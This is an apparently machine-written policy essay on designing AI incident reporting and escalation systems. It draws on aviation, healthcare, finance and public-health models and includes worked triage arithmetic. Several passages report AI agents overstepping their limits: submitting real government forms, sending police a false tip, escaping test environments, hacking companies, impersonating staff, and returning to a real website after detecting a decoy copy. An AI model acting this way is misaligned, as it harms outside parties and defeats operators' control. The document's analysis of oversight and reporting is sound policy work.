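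In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine how nine American industries report incidents: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices, which are listed for ASRS in the last column of the table.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
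|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or public bodies | Mainly people who work in aviation, to the space agency NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| Whether harm has occurred | A hazard, exposure to a hazard, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
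| Compulsion | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | Safety warnings and a public database without names |

### Learning or accountability

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

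In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report to ask questions, and NASA removes names before sharing anything. A fully anonymous system would rule out such calls. It also might not remove the fear of being identified, which studies have found persists even in anonymous systems.

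ASRS also offers a safe harbour, a rule that limits the penalties for people who report promptly and honestly. A pilot who files within ten days generally avoids a fine or a licence suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots with another recent violation. The FAA can still act on a reported violation if it obtains evidence elsewhere.

Regulators may have their own reason to avoid collecting reports, since a long list of failures can make them look bad. This is another argument for giving the job to a body like NASA. But a body without powers can't compel anyone to fix the problems reported to it.

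### Voluntary and compulsory reports

The aviation model has not worked everywhere. American railways have a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they considered it ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener than the railways. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI developers could make a regulator too sympathetic to them.

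A legal duty to report produces information that companies would not volunteer. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for problems with medicines and medical devices, come from manufacturers that are legally required to report. Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

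The same study shows how a badly drafted exemption can weaken a duty to report. Some states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints related to data breaches fell by about 13 percent. Vague wording has a similar effect. When the rules on car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that faults were defects or had anything to do with safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same faults.

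### Who sees the failure

Companies often don't know what happens to their products after the sale. In a European Commission survey, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a public authority. An AI regulator that waits for complaints from the public would probably miss most failures, unless businesses that sell AI services have to pass complaints on to it. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems.

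Several sources together give a fuller picture than one. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed.

When there are many reporting channels, people may not know which one to use. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center solves this by taking reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies at a single point of contact and passing each one to the right agency. A similar center for AI would help with the jurisdiction problem, because a parent worried about a chatbot would not have to work out which agency is responsible.

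The type of incident also matters. Most of the systems Wei and Heim studied do not handle both safety and rights, partly because until recently people rather than machines committed most rights violations. False arrests based on facial recognition are among the best-documented harms from AI, but they would fit poorly into a system modelled on aviation. Security incidents need different treatment again, because a public description of a weakness can help the next attacker.

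### When reports help and when they pile up

Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. By another estimate, near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They therefore offer many more chances to learn, but only if someone reads the reports.

ASRS received a little over two million reports in its first 47 years, or roughly 43,000 a year. Aviation specialists read each one and send out a warning when a report describes a serious hazard. Wei and Heim conclude that the system has produced safety information that no other source had. It is harder to say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

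England's health service had a much larger system, the National Reporting and Learning System, which ran from 2003 to 2024. By the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year, as many as ASRS had collected in almost half a century. National staff could not read them all. Clinicians individually reviewed those that described death or severe harm, less than 1 percent of the total. The rest went mainly into statistics, although hospitals were supposed to review their own incidents.

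The unread reports still had some value once staff knew what to look for. In 2016, a search found more than 200 cases over three years in which staff had connected patients who needed oxygen to ordinary air, because the two outlets looked alike. Hospitals received a national warning, but the mix-ups continued, and in 2021 they received a second alert with instructions to take stronger measures to make the mistake impossible.

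CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A large number of reports therefore does not show that a hospital is dangerous, since its staff may simply be more willing to report.

### Four proposals for AI

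CSET proposes combining three kinds of reporting because it thinks each leaves gaps that the others can fill. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and the public and journalists would have their own easy channel. A single federal framework would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its field. CSET also points out that the US government had already moved from voluntary standards to legal duties in parts of cybersecurity.

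*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, focuses on the most advanced developers. It notes that the public learned of the summer's breaches from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into and the developers themselves, even though several places already had reporting laws. The brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would cover events like the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test and injured nobody. The brief also calls for independent investigations and rules on preserving data.

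GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. But a safe harbour for AI would mainly protect a company that may have profited from taking the risk. ASRS mostly avoids this difficulty because it protects an individual pilot who made a mistake. A cautious version for AI could waive the penalty for late or incomplete safety paperwork but leave victims free to sue. It could also exclude companies that first hid the problem, just as ASRS excludes deliberate violations.

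In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab object to the focus on frontier developers. The Act decides whom to cover largely by how much computing went into training a model, but they argue that the danger of an AI agent depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it has and where people use it. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

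Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents. They also note that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive not to report. They recommend making reports easier to file and documenting conflicts of interest.

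This proposal would catch failures that GovAI's would miss, but it would also apply to many small firms with no safety staff. A sensible compromise would be to require little of these firms, perhaps a short form and a copy of the agent's logs, and leave the detailed analysis to the developer or a public body.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, such as the type and severity of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. Only seven are mandatory, so a person who knows little about the technology can still file a report. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, and each country decides how to use it. Its main benefit would be comparable data, so that a regulator in Canada could see whether a fault reported there was the same as one reported in Japan.

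### The visa applications and the White House

The US federal government began building its own process in October 2026, after an incident that would have been easy to treat as a joke. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

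In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic later restricted its models' access to live websites during tests.

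Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (the administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence") announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). But the statement mentioned no penalty for companies that stay silent, and it cited no law, only a memorandum of understanding that the leading developers had signed.

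The White House responded much faster to these harmless applications than any authority had to the Hugging Face incident. One likely reason is that the federal government was the affected party, so it did not need a complaint from anyone else. The timing probably mattered too, since officials had just seen a summer of more serious breaches.

At its first formal meeting the following week, the task force asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for companies to report incidents. The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then published ten voluntary practices. Three of them cover reporting to the affected parties, the government and the public.

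NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Both definitions are much broader than the test in California's SB 53, and the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach each appear to qualify.

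In another respect, the federal definition is narrow. It excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions, and the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Most of the thirteen incidents compared above would fall outside it. People asked for the Westfield images and the fake Biden call, and the deaths linked to companion chatbots did not involve an agent exceeding its task. A federal system built on this definition could work as intended and still receive no reports of the harms that have led to the most legislation.

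The process also lacks the separation between learning and enforcement that made ASRS credible. None of the three agencies regulates AI developers, which should make it easier for companies to be frank with them. But one of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which was reportedly conducting its own inquiry into AI developers. A company's lawyers would think carefully before sending the task force a candid account of what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes more generally that the details most useful for preventing the next incident are also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

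The administration may be trying to address this. In November, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software company Emergent, reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The terms are unclear, and an appeal to agencies doesn't bind a court or a state attorney general. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the protection covers only regulators' penalties and companies still pay for the damage they cause.

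As of the end of November, no federal law clearly required AI companies to report such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that Congress could create a reporting regime. Until it does, the "not optional" duty depends on how much companies fear displeasing the White House.

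### The burden on companies

A developer with customers in many places could soon have to report the same event several times, which would take engineers' time away from fixing the fault. California's deadline differs from the one that New York and Illinois will apply from the start of 2027, and the EU and the federal task force have their own expectations.

A common form would help, and so would reporting in two stages, which Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents. The company would send a short notice soon after discovering the problem and add the details later. OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows why the short notice matters. After one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early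 findings before its internal investigation finished.

### Too many reports

Lower thresholds would bring in many more reports. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of test agents may have escaped their environments over the summer of 2026. The federal definition covers only "significant" actions, but the agencies have left a scale of severity for future work, so companies might report everything or almost nothing, depending on how cautious they are.

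The volume of reports could be manageable. Suppose a country has 100 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each. If companies reported them all and an analyst spent 20 minutes on each report, reading all 30,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. Investigating even 1 percent of them would take far longer. England's experience suggests that the number of readers has to grow with the number of reports, and that a legislature that lowers the reporting threshold without paying for staff will mostly get statistics.

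### Dangerous details

A full report on how an agent escaped its test environment could teach people, and perhaps other models, how to repeat the escape. Accounts of successful escapes could end up in the training data of later models, as articles about Sydney did. A government archive of unfixed weaknesses would also attract foreign spies.

This objection is stronger against publication than against reporting. A company can give the authority a complete account and publish a shorter one after fixing the weakness, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. The delay needs a limit, though, because some reports would never appear if publication had to wait for a complete fix. Wei and Heim note that engineers can often patch a security flaw, while unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove.

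### Selective reporting

Companies may report the incidents that make them look responsible and leave out the rest. According to California, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its losses of control. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

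Deciding who should report an incident is harder when there is a second witness. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice.

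Both organisations published detailed reports, though no law required them to. Trajectory even described a gap in its oversight that occurred while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was open because it knew the other would publish, but concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

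The pressure works only when the agent affects someone outside the company who notices. Nobody outside will see an agent that deceives its developer or copies files within the developer's own network, so those incidents will become known only if employees can report them safely or the law lets an inspector look at the logs. For incidents that affect outsiders, an authority could also invite the affected organisations to report, and compare their accounts with the developer's. If Hugging Face reported an incident and OpenAI did not, that alone would be a reason to ask questions.

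## Sorting reports and deciding which to escalate

An authority that receives reports from several sources has to decide which to read first. Triage means sorting reports by urgency and severity, and escalation means passing a case to a body with more authority or resources because it meets set criteria.

The AI field has no standard method for sorting incident reports or deciding which to escalate. Sidhu and colleagues found no shared scheme for classifying AI incidents, so two authorities may give the same event different priorities. Companies run automated monitors, but these produce many alerts that staff have to check by hand. The monitors also miss many incidents. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

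Gomez and colleagues have proposed eight criteria for escalating incidents and tried them on real cases. They arrived at the eight by narrowing down 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and older systems in fields such as public health and finance. The criteria are meant to identify incidents that need a response from several countries, so an incident that is screened out may still need a national response.

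### Eight gates and three outcomes

Officials take each incident that AI developers notice or that reaches the public databases through eight gates in order. The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if other countries should get a warning or help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

| Gate | What officials check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
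| 1. AI's role | Whether an AI system helped to cause the event | Discard if it clearly did not; keep the case open if the evidence is weak |
| 2. Scope | Whether the law excludes the system, as the EU AI Act excludes military AI | Discard if it does |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Whether a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; whether a dangerous model's weights have leaked without confirmed containment; or whether the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system | Escalate if any one applies, even without known harm |
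| 4. Pattern | Whether the event shares a root cause with other recent ones | Judge the group as a single incident |
| 5. Severity | Whether harm in any of ten categories, such as physical injury or privacy, has reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale | Escalate if it has |
| 6. Spread | Whether harm has occurred in two or more countries, or is still spreading across a border | Escalate if two countries have suffered harm, if containment needs action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
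| 7. Permanent damage | Whether a contained incident did permanent damage that affects other countries | Escalate if it did |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly averted event would have been severe, and whether the same fault could affect other developers or countries | Alert if both are true; discard everything else |

At the pattern gate, officials look back about 30 days for events with a shared technical cause, such as the same model. They look back 60 days for events in a shared setting, such as companion apps, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different companies' models, because that takes longer to notice.

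Permanence is hard to judge early on. Gomez and colleagues split it into four questions: whether someone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and repair the effects on society. For example, a company can block a website that feeds propaganda to its models, but removing what the models have already learned may require retraining them, and public trust is hard to restore.

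### The trial on ten incidents

The outcomes below come from Gomez and colleagues, and the last column follows the step-by-step accounts in the longer version of their paper.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Spread |
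| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread |
| A propaganda campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity |
| The part of that campaign that planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
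| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role |
| Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI's role |

Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to ten incidents that they had chosen themselves. The trial can expose gaps, but it can't show that officials would reach the same decisions. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and they propose exercises with policymakers and developers. They also picked the incidents to cover serious types of risk. A fair test would need plenty of trivial incidents too, to measure how often using the framework leads to escalating ones that should be ignored.

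The three discarded cases are the most revealing. In the ricin case, nobody had established whether the accused, a qualified doctor, had used AI at all. Under the framework's own rule, weak evidence about AI's role should keep a case open, so it is unclear why this one was discarded. If AI help had been confirmed, it would have been escalated immediately. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status.

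The World Health Organization (WHO) has a better default. Under its *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a disease outbreak that does not meet the criteria is "not notified at this stage", and officials reassess it when they know more. Under that rule, the ricin case would have stayed open for reassessment.

The military case would probably have been the most severe of the ten. Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify 37,000 targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each, although the military disputes this description. The case went no further because the framework follows the exclusions in existing law and proposes none of its own. Gomez and colleagues suggest that officials should at least record such incidents and refer them to another body.

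In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but decided the danger did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The framework discards the case because the AI was a possible source of warning, not a known cause of the shooting. This is consistent, but it leaves out a company's failure to escalate, which a system like this should arguably help prevent.

The framework correctly escalated Grok's images, but the case reveals another weakness. According to the shorter version of the paper, the severity gate caught the images. According to the longer version, they reached only level 3 and escalated because people in many countries had suffered harm. The longer version calls the severity test "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The scale also has no adjustment for child victims, although content sexualising minors made up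 nearly 10 percent of what one research group recovered.

However, the spread gate has no minimum severity. Read literally, it would also have escalated Microsoft's Tay, because people in several countries read its racist messages and "toxic or malicious content" is one of the harm categories. Almost any failure of a chatbot with users worldwide would qualify. If the gate required a severity of at least level 3, Grok's images would still have been escalated, but Tay probably would not.

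### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues identified four design faults from the trial and a comparison with existing laws. One is that most reporting duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after someone has been harmed. A developer may discover that its model helped a stranger with a biological weapon, but it cannot see what the stranger does next. The people who later see the harm may not know that an AI system was involved.

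Some argue for escalating reports before harm occurs when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. Current EU practice is much slower. Under the voluntary code for general-purpose models, providers can include near misses in their reports on serious incidents, but this information may arrive only in updates sent every four weeks or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

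One proposed remedy is borrowed from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires notification. Other events require it if officials answer yes to at least two of four questions: is the effect on health serious, is the event unusual, may it spread abroad, and may it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a qualifying event, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. They do not have to know the cause first, because the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* covers events "of unknown causes or sources".

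The framework's immediate triggers are meant to work like the list of diseases, but they are harder to recognise. No test can confirm "expert-level" help with a weapon or a developer's loss of control the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could not have confirmed that it was able to stop the attack, because it did not know that its own agents were responsible. That arguably counts as loss of control, but a company's lawyers could reply that the engineers were always able to switch the agents off. A list of AI events that always require a report would need examples that settle such disputes in advance.

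*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) bases reporting on each developer's own safety claims instead of a fixed list of incidents. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough. If it later discovered an event that weakened one of those claims, it would have to report the event within 24 hours. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents could not reach the open internet would have to report an agent that did, even if the agent did nothing harmful there.

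This ties the threshold to the company's own promises, so a vague promise would produce few reports. A government would have to check the company's claims before relying on them. The proposal also requires the case only before deployment, but the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. To cover such incidents, developers would need to write these cases before testing dangerous abilities.

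### Judging incidents one at a time

Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour during the peak. An official who assessed them one by one would find thousands of moderate harms but none serious enough to escalate. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a rule for adding up related events.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) already requires European financial firms to count minor computer failures together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, although the smallest are exempt. The rule exists because repeated small failures can reveal a serious weakness in how a firm manages its systems.

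Although a bank can see all of its own failures, an AI company cannot see whether a rival's chatbot has the same fault. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central body with data from several developers could find most of these patterns. Even those data would not always be enough. Three of the four recorded incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents, in some cases months or years later, when the framework's 30- to 90-day windows would have closed, and the framework has no procedure for reopening them.

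Longer windows would help, but the definition of a root cause matters more. Officials will miss the pattern if the definition is too narrow, but one as broad as "chatbots agree with their users too readily" will group nearly every complaint about a chatbot into a single incident with no end.

### Thresholds that nobody can test

A company can also fail to report because it cannot tell whether an event qualifies. To apply the EU AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. That could take lawyers much longer than the Act's reporting deadlines allow.

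SB 53's catastrophic-risk test uses clear numerical thresholds, but they are so high that a cyberattack that left 10,000 people with documented psychological harm could fall short of them.

The EU's financial rules are a useful middle course because staff can measure most of what they need to classify an incident. An incident meets one threshold if it affects more than 10 percent of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. Other thresholds cover incidents that last longer than 24 hours, affect at least two EU countries, or cost more than €100,000. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and meets two thresholds. Malicious access to systems behind critical functions counts as major whatever the damage. The European Commission requires firms to estimate the number of clients affected when they lack exact figures, rather than wait for them.

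A rule for AI incidents could use the number of users who received a dangerous answer, the hours an agent ran outside its limits, or the number of outside systems it entered. These measures would have made the Hugging Face breach easier to classify, because the length of the attack and the number of datasets accessed are known. OpenAI might still have disputed whether software can be "malicious", so the rule should refer to unauthorised access instead.

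A company may work hard to stay just below a numerical threshold, and some harms, such as humiliation, have no obvious unit of measurement. Numerical thresholds therefore work best alongside a short list of events that always qualify and an official's power to request a report on anything else.

### Harm that continues at a steady rate

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. About 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health crisis. Many of them would presumably have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT made even a small share of them worse, the total harm could be large, and no single event would trigger a report.

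Anthropic found a comparable problem in 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 had milder potential to do so. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These figures are also estimates of potential harm, because Anthropic could not see what users did afterwards.

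Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions". Their framework handles them badly, because a harm that affects users worldwide always passes the spread gate. Officials would have to treat it as a permanent emergency or ignore it. Banks have a similar problem with card fraud, which never stops. They compare their losses with a normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

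Suppose a chatbot company checks a random sample of one million users each week and usually finds 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 26 in either direction (the square root of 700). An alarm set three times that far above the usual count would go off at about 780, so the company could detect a rise from 0.070 to 0.078 percent. With a sample of only 10,000 users, the expected count would be 7 and the alarm would need about 15 cases, so the rate would have to roughly double before the company could be confident of a change.

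Small companies would therefore need to pool their data, which requires common definitions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but do not match, so nobody can add their figures together or use them to tell which product is safer. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado call for agreement on baselines and on how large or fast a change must be to trigger escalation.

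Monitoring a rate has two weaknesses. If the company updates its baseline every month, a rise of 2 percent a month will never look abnormal, though it adds up to 27 percent in a year. A regulator could deal with this by fixing the baseline for several years. An alarm that responds only to change also won't go off while the rate holds steady, even if half a million people a week is already too many, so the regulator could set a ceiling as well. It would also need to know when the company changes its detection software, since a new classifier can move the rate overnight without any change in the users.

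### Why most alarms will be false

Officials will still get false alarms even with better criteria. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 are serious, and filters them with a checklist or an AI model. If the filter catches 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will flag 9 serious reports and 99 false alarms.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
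|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 reports, the filter flags 108, and only 9 of those, or about 8 percent, are serious. The share is low because serious reports are rare, and even a small error rate among the other 990 produces more false alarms than there are serious reports. If 100 of the 1,000 reports were serious, the same filter would produce 90 true alarms and 90 false ones.

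The filter cut the reading from 1,000 reports to 108 and missed only one serious case. More than nine in ten alarms were false, so an official who checked the flagged reports might still conclude that the filter was useless. The share of false alarms is a poor measure of a filter unless one also knows how much reading it saved and what it missed.

A second check could reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first filter and its errors were independent, it would keep about 8 of the 9 serious reports and 10 of the 99 others. Nearly half of the remaining reports would be serious, but the authority would have missed about two of the original ten. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much harm a missed case would do.

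### When a report is worth escalating

A simple calculation makes that trade explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a report is serious, *L* the loss that a prompt review could avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the review. Escalating the report costs *C* for certain and saves *L* with probability *p*, so the expected benefit is *pL* − *C*. The authority should escalate when this is positive:

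*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

In the example above, a flagged report has a 1 in 12 chance of being serious. If a review costs $5,000, reviewing a flagged report is worthwhile when the avoidable loss exceeds $60,000. An unflagged report has a 1 in 892 chance of being serious, so reviewing it is worthwhile only when the avoidable loss exceeds about $4.5 million. An authority that expected every serious case to cost $10 million should skip the filter and review all 1,000 reports.

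*L* includes only the harm that a review could still prevent. It is close to zero for a terrible event that is over and cannot recur, though an investigation may be justified on other grounds. For the same reason, the threshold should be lower for irreversible harm. Suppose two reports each have a 2 percent chance of being serious and each involve a possible loss of $1 million. In the first, a chatbot may have overcharged customers, and the company could refund 95 percent of the money later. A prompt review would avoid only $50,000 if the report is serious, so its expected value is $1,000 and a $5,000 review can wait. In the second, an agent may be publishing medical records, which nobody can make private again. If a prompt review could prevent the whole loss, its expected value is $20,000, and the authority should begin at once.

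Severity has a similar effect. If the avoidable loss is $1 billion, a probability of 1 in 200,000 is enough to justify the $5,000.

Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In 1974, they showed that when damage may be irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, it is worth giving something up to keep one's options open. The framework therefore starts by rating the damage as permanent as the first evidence allows, and lowers that rating as more information arrives.

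Applied without limits, this rule would give every report top priority, because a worried analyst can imagine a catastrophe behind almost any of them. An authority with a fixed number of staff should instead rank cases by expected avoidable loss per hour of review and work down the list. *C* should also account for frequent false alarms, since staff who have checked a hundred harmless reports may read the next one carelessly.

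The same calculation works for stronger measures if officials replace the cost of a review with the cost of the measure. Shutting down a popular service might cost users and the company $10 million. If the shutdown would avoid a loss of $100 million, officials should order it only when they see at least a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. They need almost no evidence to justify a phone call to the developer. Authorities can therefore start with inexpensive steps and use each one to improve their estimate of *p* before they consider an expensive one.

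Companies that make the same calculation based on their own interests will escalate too few reports. Much of the harm from an AI incident falls on other people, so a company's *L* is smaller than the public's. Its *C* is larger because reporting the incident brings it embarrassment and legal costs. This is a reason for the law to set the threshold rather than leave it to developers, even though they usually have the best information about *p*.

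All the amounts here are invented, and real officials would often have to guess them. Some harms also have no agreed value. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements. The calculation is still useful for checking whether an authority treats reports consistently. An authority that spends weeks on an offensive chatbot and an afternoon on leaked medical records should be able to explain which part of the calculation justifies the difference.

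### How publicity should count

International coverage is some evidence that an incident deserves attention, but it is a poor measure of severity. How much it should change *p* depends on what journalists choose to cover. Nobody has measured how much more likely serious incidents are to become international news, but suppose they are three times as likely as others and make up 1 percent of all incidents. A publicized incident would then have about a 3 percent chance of being serious. A $5,000 review of it would be worthwhile if the avoidable loss from a serious incident were at least $170,000, compared with $500,000 for an incident chosen at random. If journalists prefer strange stories to harmful ones, coverage may not indicate severity at all.

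The EU's financial rules give publicity a limited role in classifying incidents. The European Commission counts media coverage as damage to a firm's reputation, which meets one of the thresholds for a major incident. The incident must also affect a critical service and normally meet a second threshold.

Public health officials use news to decide what to investigate. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. The next day, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for more information, which it could do without knowing how dangerous the disease was.

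WHO also treats strangeness as a warning sign. Whether an event is "unusual or unexpected" is one of the four questions in its instrument, so a bizarre outbreak has one of the two positive answers needed for notification before anyone has shown that it is serious. Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a criterion but left it out because it does not justify escalation by itself. WHO's method avoids that objection because novelty alone does not trigger notification. By analogy, Tay was unusual but had little potential to spread to other systems. Microsoft's Sydney was also unusual, but similar personas later appeared in other companies' models. An official in February 2023 could reasonably have asked whether that might happen.

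Publicity can also change how much harm an incident goes on to cause. The flood of Grok images followed Elon Musk's own post, so publicity probably increased the harm that a quick response could have prevented. With Tay, public embarrassment led Microsoft to remove the bot quickly, which left little harm to prevent. Officials can account for both effects by estimating how much harm is still to come, without rating an incident as more severe because it is famous.

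A lack of coverage should not lower the rating either. A credit-scoring model that overcharges people in poor districts may do more damage than a chatbot that insults a journalist, and its victims may never find out. To keep headlines from influencing the rating, staff could work from plain summaries, as the coders would in the press coverage study suggested earlier. If an authority spent an hour on each of 1,000 publicized incidents a year, this would take a little over half of one person's time.

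## Investigation and the duty to act on findings

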